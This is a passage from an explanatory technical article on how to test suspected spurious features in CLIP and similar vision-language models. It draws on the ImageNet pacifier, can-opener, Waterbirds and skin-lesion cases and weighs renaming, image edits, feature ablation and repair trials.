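| "pacifier", if CLIP links pacifiers with babies | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

For typical images, the new name beats "water bottle" in both groups whichever explanation is true, so the accuracy gap disappears either way. But in the last row the baby still adds 0.04 to the score, and CLIP could fail again if a stronger rival came along. For a class name with vector $t$ and images with vectors $x$, the quantity to compare is

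$$G(t)=E[x\cdot t\mid s=1]-E[x\cdot t\mid s=0],$$

where $s=1$ again marks the images with the concept. If $G$ falls from 0.04 to 0.01 when "baby" is dropped, the word accounted for about three quarters of the difference. If it stays at 0.04, the cause is elsewhere. It could be an association that CLIP has learned between pacifiers and babies, or a confounder such as the size of the pacifier, and renaming can't tell these apart.

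Waterbirds is close to a real example, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the two backgrounds. When Ranasinghe and colleagues used species names instead, accuracy on waterbirds was much higher than in the other study, but the gaps were nearly the same. This suggests that the word "water" causes little of the gap, although the two studies also scored the images differently.

Some classes are hard to rename. ImageNet's synonym for "can opener" is "tin opener", but "tin" also refers to the can. "Opener" alone avoids mentioning the can, but it also covers bottle openers and letter openers. One could compare several imperfect names, or check how often pictures of cans without an opener match "can opener".

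It's also easy to choose a name that happens to fit the test images. Kisel and colleagues found their replacement names by trial and error, and "kayak" reached 100% accuracy for the class "canoe" because every validation image in that class shows a kayak. The training images mostly show canoes, so the same name might do badly on them. Anyone who tries many names should use half of the images to choose one and the other half to measure the gap.

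### Does the pacifier class contain feeding bottles?

ImageNet's name for the "baby pacifier" class is "nipple". Yang and colleagues identify the class as number 680 in their fine-tuning results, and the label list in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* gives "nipple" for that number. OpenAI's list has "baby pacifier" in the same position, between "necklace" and "notebook computer".

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet. Open English Wordnet, which continues that database, lists two meanings for "nipple", the body part and "a flexible cap on a baby's feeding bottle or pacifier". The ImageNet class is an object class, so the second meaning applies.

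The class probably contains both because of how ImageNet was labelled. According to Kisel and colleagues, workers saw a definition and only had to confirm that the object was in the picture. A photograph of a feeding bottle with a teat would pass. ImageNet has separate classes for beer, pill, soda, water and wine bottles, but none for feeding bottles.

If the class does include many feeding bottles, this could explain both the gap and the odd confusion with "water bottle". A feeding bottle looks more like a water bottle than a pacifier does. CLIP has to choose a label from the list, and "water bottle" is arguably a better label for a feeding bottle than "baby pacifier".

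Judging by the published accuracy, CLIP was probably right on 8 of the 26 validation images without a baby and on all 24 with one. If the 18 errors were all feeding bottles and the other 32 images all showed pacifiers, CLIP would have recognised every pacifier, with or without a baby, and the gap would still be 69 points. The real images are unlikely to divide so neatly. Some may show babies drinking from bottles, for example, and CLIP may have labelled these correctly because of the word "baby".

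The fine-tuning results fit this explanation too. Yang and colleagues trained CLIP on the labels of just two classes, baby pacifier and water bottle. Ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%, the same gain as their own method, which was designed to weaken the link with babies. If the problem was that CLIP had not learned which class the labels put feeding bottles in, any training on the labels should fix it. But training on labels often helps for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence.

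The saliency maps that highlight babies' faces, by contrast, suggest that the baby does affect the score, but they can't show why. A map for the text "baby pacifier" could highlight a face either because CLIP associates faces with pacifiers or because the text contains "baby".

Checking this would take a few minutes. One way is to sort the 50 validation images into pacifiers and feeding bottles and calculate the gap for the pacifiers alone. Another is to add "baby bottle" to the list of classes. If most of the images that CLIP classified as water bottles move to the new class, CLIP recognised the object and the class name caused the errors. Until someone checks, the best-known example of a spurious feature in CLIP is doubtful, although the baby may still account for part of the gap.

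### Wrong labels

An accuracy gap can also come from pictures with the wrong label. Suppose a share $e_1$ of the images with a concept and a share $e_0$ of those without it are wrongly labelled. If CLIP is right on a share $a$ of the correctly labelled images in both groups, and never gives the wrong label for the others, the gap is

$$\delta=a\,(e_0-e_1).$$

Wrong labels create an accuracy gap when they are more common with one kind of background. If they are equally common in both groups, they don't create a gap, and they shrink a real one.

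Wrong labels could create an accuracy gap in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, but many pictures in the class show actual tigers. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues consider a good estimate of the real share. Suppose that 238 of 1,000 images show tigers, and that half of the 1,000 include furniture but none of the tiger images do. If a model recognises 80% of the real tiger cats in each half and calls every tiger a tiger, its accuracy is 80% with furniture and about 42% without. The 38-point gap would come entirely from the tigers mislabelled as tiger cats.

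Label errors cluster in some classes. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the validation images for four related animals. The original label was correct for 68% of the images labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel", 32% of those labelled "polecat" and 2% of those labelled "black-footed ferret". 80% of the "black-footed ferret" images show domestic ferrets, which people often photograph at home.

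Relabelling doesn't always settle which label is correct. Several earlier studies corrected ImageNet's validation labels, and 57% of the images were reviewed by more than one study, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set. Yang and colleagues mention this relabelling but don't pursue the issue because they were interested only in spurious correlations.

In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five experts reviewed the 676 apparent mistakes that a large image classifier made on 20,000 validation images. In 298 cases (44%), they judged that the classifier's answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was at fault. In one case, the classifier had answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being one was its yellow colour. To confirm that the answer was correct, the experts had to identify the city from a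 bridge in the background and find pictures of the same model of taxi there.

The experts classified 78% of the remaining 378 mistakes as fine-grained and 14% as spurious correlations. These shares don't apply to the ImageNet search on CLIP. The classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels and got 89.5% of the images right, so wrong labels make up a larger part of its few errors than they would for a weaker model. The spurious correlation category was also broad enough to include answers that bore no resemblance to the labelled object. The experts judged mistakes by looking at the image, so they could easily have missed those caused by the absence of a familiar concept.

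### Several objects in one picture

ImageNet gives each picture one label, but Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. One picture labelled "computer mouse" contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a desk, a printer and an iPod. A model that answers "desk" is marked wrong, even though the picture shows a desk.

This could affect two of the published suspects. CLIP confused both erasers and pencil sharpeners with pencil cases, where people often keep them. If a photograph shows an eraser next to a pencil case, "pencil case" is a correct answer. A photograph of a hand holding an eraser is less likely to include a pencil case. The hand could then have a positive gap even if it made no difference to how well CLIP recognises erasers.

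The search alone couldn't have revealed this, because Yang and colleagues removed all ImageNet classes, including pencil cases, from the list of concepts. One could recalculate the gaps using labels that allow several correct answers per picture, as Vasudevan and colleagues did, but the existing labels of this kind may not be complete enough. In their study, 221 of the 676 apparent mistakes were answers that nobody had reviewed for those pictures, and the experts judged that in 140 of these the model was right or the original label was wrong. For the eraser, it would be safer to look at the pictures that CLIP called pencil cases and count how many contain one.

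## Testing a suspected cause by changing the image or the model

Instead of renaming a class, one can keep the text fixed and edit the image, for example by removing the baby from a photograph and checking whether CLIP still recognises the pacifier. The pacifier keeps its size, angle, lighting and label, so none of these can explain a change in CLIP's answer.

An intervention like this measures the concept's own effect on the pictures that contain it, $E[Y_1-Y_0\mid s=1]$, without the confounders that also contribute to an accuracy gap. It can give a clear result with few pictures. Suppose someone edits the babies out of 100 photographs, and CLIP's answer changes from right to wrong in 20 and from wrong to right in 2. The baby accounts for 18 points of accuracy on these pictures. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,000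 trials.

But the edit may change more than the baby. It can leave a smear or an odd texture that CLIP may react to. One can check this by editing out something of the same size that shouldn't matter, such as a cushion. Removing the baby can also make the picture unnatural, with a pacifier floating where a mouth used to be, and a model may behave differently on such pictures than on real ones. If the pacifier was in the baby's mouth, the editor also has to invent the part that the mouth covered.

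Even a perfect edit doesn't show why the baby matters. CLIP may have learned to associate babies with pacifiers, or it may be matching the word "baby" in the class name. Testing both versions of each picture with the class names "baby pacifier" and "pacifier" would help distinguish these explanations. If removing the baby lowers the score only for "baby pacifier", the word is the cause.

### Reddening pictures of skin lesions

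Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other skin lesions, using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. Their analysis of the vectors' components suggested that the classifier used a red hue in the background as evidence against melanoma. To check, they doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum of 1.

| Lesion | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on reddened images |
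|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Not melanoma | 68.1% | 82.8% |

Reddening moved the answers towards "not melanoma" in both groups, as the researchers expected. The average of the two accuracies fell by only 3 points, so a test that didn't separate the classes would have missed most of the effect. If the edit had just damaged the images, accuracy should have fallen for both kinds of lesion. The exception would be if the classifier tends to answer "not melanoma" when the picture is unclear. Doubling the green values instead would be a good control.

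The edit reddens both the lesion and the skin around it, so the experiment shows that the classifier relies on redness but not whether the redness has to be in the lesion or the surrounding skin. This matters because some melanomas are pink or red. The edit can also reduce contrast. If the skin has a red value of 0.8 and the lesion 0.4, doubling both and capping them at 1 gives 1 and 0.8, which halves the difference between them. Reddening only the skin outside the lesion would test more directly whether the classifier relies on the background.

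Dreyer and colleagues also changed the classifier. They computed a "red" direction by subtracting the average vector of images with little red from that of images with a lot of red. They then trained a new classifier while moving each image's vector a random distance along this direction, which made redness a less reliable clue. Reddening the images now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This is evidence that redness, not some other side effect of the edit, caused most of the original drop, though the direction may mix the redness of the lesion with that of the skin.

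The result comes from a classifier trained on labels and may not hold for zero-shot classification. In the same study's ImageNet tests, classifying images by matching them with text was more robust to spurious correlations than using linear classifiers.

### Generated scenes with and without a suspect

Researchers can also generate new images instead of editing photographs. The SpuriVerse benchmark, by Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied the pacifier), began with 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o classified 1,717 of these errors as caused by a misleading feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these classifications. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining.

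For each of the 194 cases, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. A case passed if at least one of three chat models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature than without it. Only 124 cases (64%) passed, although people had found all 194 explanations convincing, so this test is worth running even after a person has accepted an explanation.

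Some of the cases that passed may still be due to chance. With ten pictures per group, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If a feature has no effect and a model is right 80% of the time, the model will show a difference that large about 8% of the time. With three models that err independently, the chance that at least one shows such a difference is about 22%, or 34% if the models are right half the time. A second set of pictures for the 124 cases would show how many of the differences persist.

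Generated pictures also differ in ways the description doesn't mention. An image generator learns from photographs in which umbrellas and grey skies appear together, so asking for an umbrella may also darken the sky. People checked the pictures and corrected the descriptions, but slightly duller light is easy to overlook.

### Removing the object

A model that recognises an object from its surroundings may still report the object after someone removes it. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on three chat models, using images from HardImageNet and COCO, where annotators had outlined each object. They dropped the tokens (the vectors for the image patches) that covered the object before the image encoder processed them, then asked the models whether the object was in the picture. The table shows how often the models answered "yes". A blank image is completely black.

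| Pictures | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardImageNet, with concept | 50.2% | 31.5% | 45.7% |
| HardImageNet, without concept | 37.2% | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Blank, asked about HardImageNet objects | 6.6% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| COCO, with concept | 35.3% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| COCO, without concept | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Blank, asked about COCO objects | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2-VL falsely detected the missing object in half of the HardImageNet pictures that contained the strongest spurious concept. But it also did so in 37% of the pictures without that concept, so the concept can account for only about 13 percentage points. Other parts of the scene probably explain some of the 37%. Removing the object's tokens may also contribute, because it leaves a hole in the shape of the object and may leave its shadow or reflection.

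Removing tokens may itself cause some of the false reports. On COCO pictures that never contained the object or the concept, Qwen2-VL falsely reported the object 1.8% of the time, compared with 15.1% after token removal. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the higher rates arise because the models haven't seen images with missing tokens before. Dropping the same number of tokens from unrelated pictures would help show how much the removal alone contributes.

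The 13-point difference also comes from comparing different photographs, since the researchers removed the object but not the concept. A closer test would drop the concept's tokens and keep the object's. This wouldn't work directly on the CLIP model from the pacifier study, because its ResNet-50 image encoder doesn't use tokens, so one would have to paint over the baby instead.

Hosseini and colleagues also removed the language part of the model. They averaged the image encoder's vectors for all patches of each image and trained a simple classifier on these averages for each HardImageNet class. The gaps averaged about 6 points, close to those of the full Qwen2-VL, so a model can have such gaps without a language part. However, the classifiers could have learned some of the shortcuts from their own training images.

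### Models with a planted fault

Measuring how well a search for spurious features works requires models whose faults are already known. In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) made 654 such models by changing the training data. For each one, they chose a feature and a class, such as a red rectangle and "sandal", and fine-tuned a contrastive model on images in which the two usually appeared together. To make sure the model had learned the link, they kept it only if its accuracy was at least 10 points higher on the chosen class, and at least 10 points lower on some other class, when the feature was present.

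RaVL, the search method they propose, works on regions of an image and needs no list of concepts:

1. Divide each test image into regions and compute a vector for each.
2. Group regions with similar vectors, so that flowers, for example, form one cluster.
3. Take the misclassified images from classes on which the model does worse when the cluster is present. In each, find the region that best matches the wrong answer. If this region belongs to the cluster in fewer than a quarter of the images, for every class, discard the cluster.
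4. Rank the remaining clusters by their accuracy gaps, added up over the classes without regard to sign. Multiply each gap by $w=2\min(n_1,n_0)/(n_1+n_0)$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of images with and without the cluster.

The weight $w$ is 1 if half the images contain the cluster and 0.1 if only 65 of 1,300 do. With a weight of 0.1, a 40-point gap counts as 4 points.

Varma and colleagues measured how many of the top ten regions showed the planted feature. They gave the correct region outlines to every method, including the accuracy-gap method from the pacifier study.

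| Method | All 654 models | 168 models with effects above 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 21.2% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| RaVL | 61.8% | 91.1% |

Across all the models, ranking by accuracy gap was no better than a random order, and even for the strongest faults it was right less than half the time. Small groups seem to cause much of the problem. On one CLIP model fine-tuned on photographs, the plain gap scored 21.2%. Weighting the gap by group size raised the score to 40.9%, and adding the check in step 3 raised it to 46.0%. Rankings by accuracy gap should therefore at least use this weighting.

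The comparison probably favours RaVL somewhat. Every model in the test had learned to make errors on other classes. Step 3 checks for these errors, which an accuracy gap within one class doesn't measure. The test also doesn't count it as a success when a method finds a real dependence that the researchers didn't plant.

RaVL's findings on ordinary models are still only suspected causes, because the search doesn't alter any images. For example, a CLIP model was 48.2 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when a shop sign with writing was visible. The sign may name the restaurant, so it could be good evidence rather than a spurious feature. Painting over the sign would show whether CLIP uses it, and replacing the writing with nonsense would show whether the words matter.

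### Reading suspects from the weights

An accuracy gap can reveal that a classifier depends on a concept only if the dataset includes pictures of the class without that concept. The BEE method in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need such pictures because it examines the classifier's weights instead of its errors.

BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Each class has a weight vector, which starts out as the text vector for the class name. Training moves it, and because it can still be compared with text vectors, one can look up which concepts it now resembles. For class $k$ with weights $w_k$ and a concept with text vector $c$, the score is

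$$w_k\cdot c-\min_{k'} w_{k'}\cdot c,$$

which is high if the concept matches this class much better than it matches the least similar class. A language model and WordNet first remove concepts that are related to any of the classes. On ImageNet, "firemen" scored highly for "fire truck".

To test the suspected causes, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of several prompts and checked them by hand. Each pair of prompts describes an animal with and without a concept that BEE had linked to another class.

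| Requested picture | Recognised the animal | Predicted the linked class |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a peafowl | 100.0% | 0.0% (fire truck) |
| firemen and a peafowl | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| a photo of a Bernese Mountain Dog | 99.8% | 0.0% (American lobster) |
| shrimp and pasta near a Bernese Mountain Dog | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| a photo of a Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0.0% (crossword) |
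| a Mexican hairless dog in the lap of a man who sits in a chair and reads a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The firemen are the most convincing case because 93% of the answers are "fire truck". Adding people to a picture probably makes the bird smaller and moves it away from the centre, which could explain why the classifier misses the bird but not why it answers "fire truck" so often. Pictures with another group of people, such as nurses, would be a better comparison than pictures without people.

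The dog results are less clear. About half of the answers for the dog with shrimp were neither the dog nor the lobster, so the pasta or the dog's size may have caused many of the errors. Shrimp also look a lot like lobsters, so some of the lobster answers may come from confusing the two. The newspaper prompt adds a man, a chair and a newspaper at once, and newspapers often contain crosswords.

All of these results come from classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. Other such classifiers also did worse with the firemen. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 30% of those peafowl, and the newer Swin-B recognised 82%. These results suggest that the classifiers learned the link from ImageNet's photographs, but they don't show whether zero-shot CLIP has it.

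### Switching off features inside CLIP

Changing a model's internal features avoids editing artefacts because the image stays the same. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) did this in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder and a linear classifier trained on Waterbirds. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation with a small number of active features, many of which a person can interpret.

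They listed the features the model used on pictures with water backgrounds and those it used on pictures with land backgrounds. Features on both lists should help identify birds, and features on only one should relate to the background. They then fixed each feature that was on only one list at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the picture. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the improvement depended on which features they chose.

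That is good evidence that the chosen features caused many of the errors, but some of those features may not represent backgrounds. Nearly all the waterbirds in the training images are on water, so a feature for webbed feet could appear only on the water list. The intervention may also have made the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird" whatever the image. Chen and colleagues report accuracy only for the two groups on land, but testing landbirds on water would settle this. Accuracy on that group should rise if the model had relied on the background, and fall if the model is now just more likely to answer "waterbird".

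### Retraining on pacifiers

Another way to test a diagnosis is to repair the suspected fault and see whether the errors go away. In the pacifier study, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of pacifiers and water bottles. They trained only the last layer of each encoder, which maps images or text into the shared space. They added terms to the training loss that pull together the vectors of examples in the same group, such as pacifiers with a baby, and push apart the vectors of different groups.

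They compared this with three alternatives: CLIP's usual contrastive training, ordinary training on labels, and Group DRO. Only Group DRO uses the baby in its loss, because it concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Saliency score, average | Saliency score, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 0.651 | 0.380 |
| Contrastive | 91.7% | 0.650 | 0.571 |
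| Ordinary, on labels | 96.2% | 0.661 | 0.454 |
| Group DRO | 93.1% | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 96.2% | 0.720 | 0.645 |

If only their own method had worked, this would have been strong evidence that the baby was the problem. But ordinary training on labels did just as well, so the success hardly helps to choose between the baby, the class name and the feeding bottles as the cause. (Ordinary training wasn't completely ignorant of the baby, since the researchers stopped it at the point with the best worst-group accuracy.)

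The tie isn't evidence against the baby as the cause either, because training on enough labelled examples can fix an error without targeting its cause. On Waterbirds, where the background clearly affects CLIP, contrastive training that ignored the background reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% with the ResNet-50, close to the new method's 77.5%.

Only the saliency scores favour the new method. They measure how well the Grad-CAM map $M_y$ for the correct class fits a box $B$ around the object, compared with the best-fitting map for any other class:

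$$\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\mathrm{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\ne y}\mathrm{IoU}(M_{y'},B)}.$$

IoU is the overlap between map and box divided by their combined area, and a score of 0.5 means that another class's map fits the box equally well. Yang and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that the model is now right for the right reasons. But the largest improvement is in the worst group, which before training was the pictures without a baby, where the map can't have moved away from a baby's face. The average score and the example maps are more relevant, though a saliency map can highlight things that a model doesn't use.

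Using only two classes limits the trial further. A baby is a good clue for telling pacifiers from water bottles, so ordinary training doesn't push CLIP to ignore it. The model could learn to recognise pacifiers in images without a baby and still rely on the baby in images that have one. Including bibs and cribs among the classes would make the baby a much less useful clue.

### Controls for a repair

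Păduraru and colleagues compared the concepts BEE had found with randomly chosen ones, a control that the pacifier trial lacked. They removed all the birds on unusual backgrounds from the Waterbirds training set, leaving no counterexamples, and then trained classifiers with a penalty for linking a class to certain concepts. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with the random concepts and 57.9% with BEE's. Both repairs use the same kind of penalty, so the 11-point difference between them is evidence that the choice of concepts mattered. On CelebA the difference was only 1 point, so the method doesn't always help.

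SpuriVerse used a similar control for chat models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on generated pictures with misleading features raised its accuracy on real photographs with *other* misleading features from 35.2% to 78.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions left accuracy at 34.4%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is often wrong in the training pictures but usually right in everyday ones. This would improve its scores on misleading pictures even if it made no better use of what they show. A repair trial should therefore also measure accuracy on ordinary images.

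### When the repair fails

The can opener trial had the same design, with letter openers as the second class. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 76.0%, while every other method lowered it to 68.0% or 72.0%. Average accuracy fell with every method, from 86.4% to between 73.9% and 80.1%.

These differences are small for so few pictures. Accuracies of 68%, 72% and 76% match 17, 18 and 19 correct answers out of 25, so the best and worst results may differ by only two pictures.

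A failed repair also doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong, because the result depends on the repair method too. Varma and colleagues tried several repairs on their models with planted faults, where the cause was known. In the 106 cases where their search had identified the cause most accurately, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% with standard fine-tuning, 30.7% with the method from the pacifier study, and 40.8% with RaVL's own repair, which trains the model to match class names with regions outside the spurious cluster.

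The choice of two classes may even have made the results for can openers worse. Cans are common in pictures of can openers and presumably rare in pictures of letter openers, so ordinary training on these two classes rewards relying on the can. That would fit the drop in worst-group accuracy if the worst group was the can openers pictured without a can. But the drop in average accuracy suggests a wider problem, such as wrong labels or the variety of can openers.

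A better trial would use more classes, including some whose pictures often contain cans, and would repeat the repair with a random concept in place of the can. One could then edit the cans out of new photographs and compare the original model with the repaired one. If the original model relied on cans and the repair worked, removing the cans should lower the original model's accuracy much more than the repaired model's.
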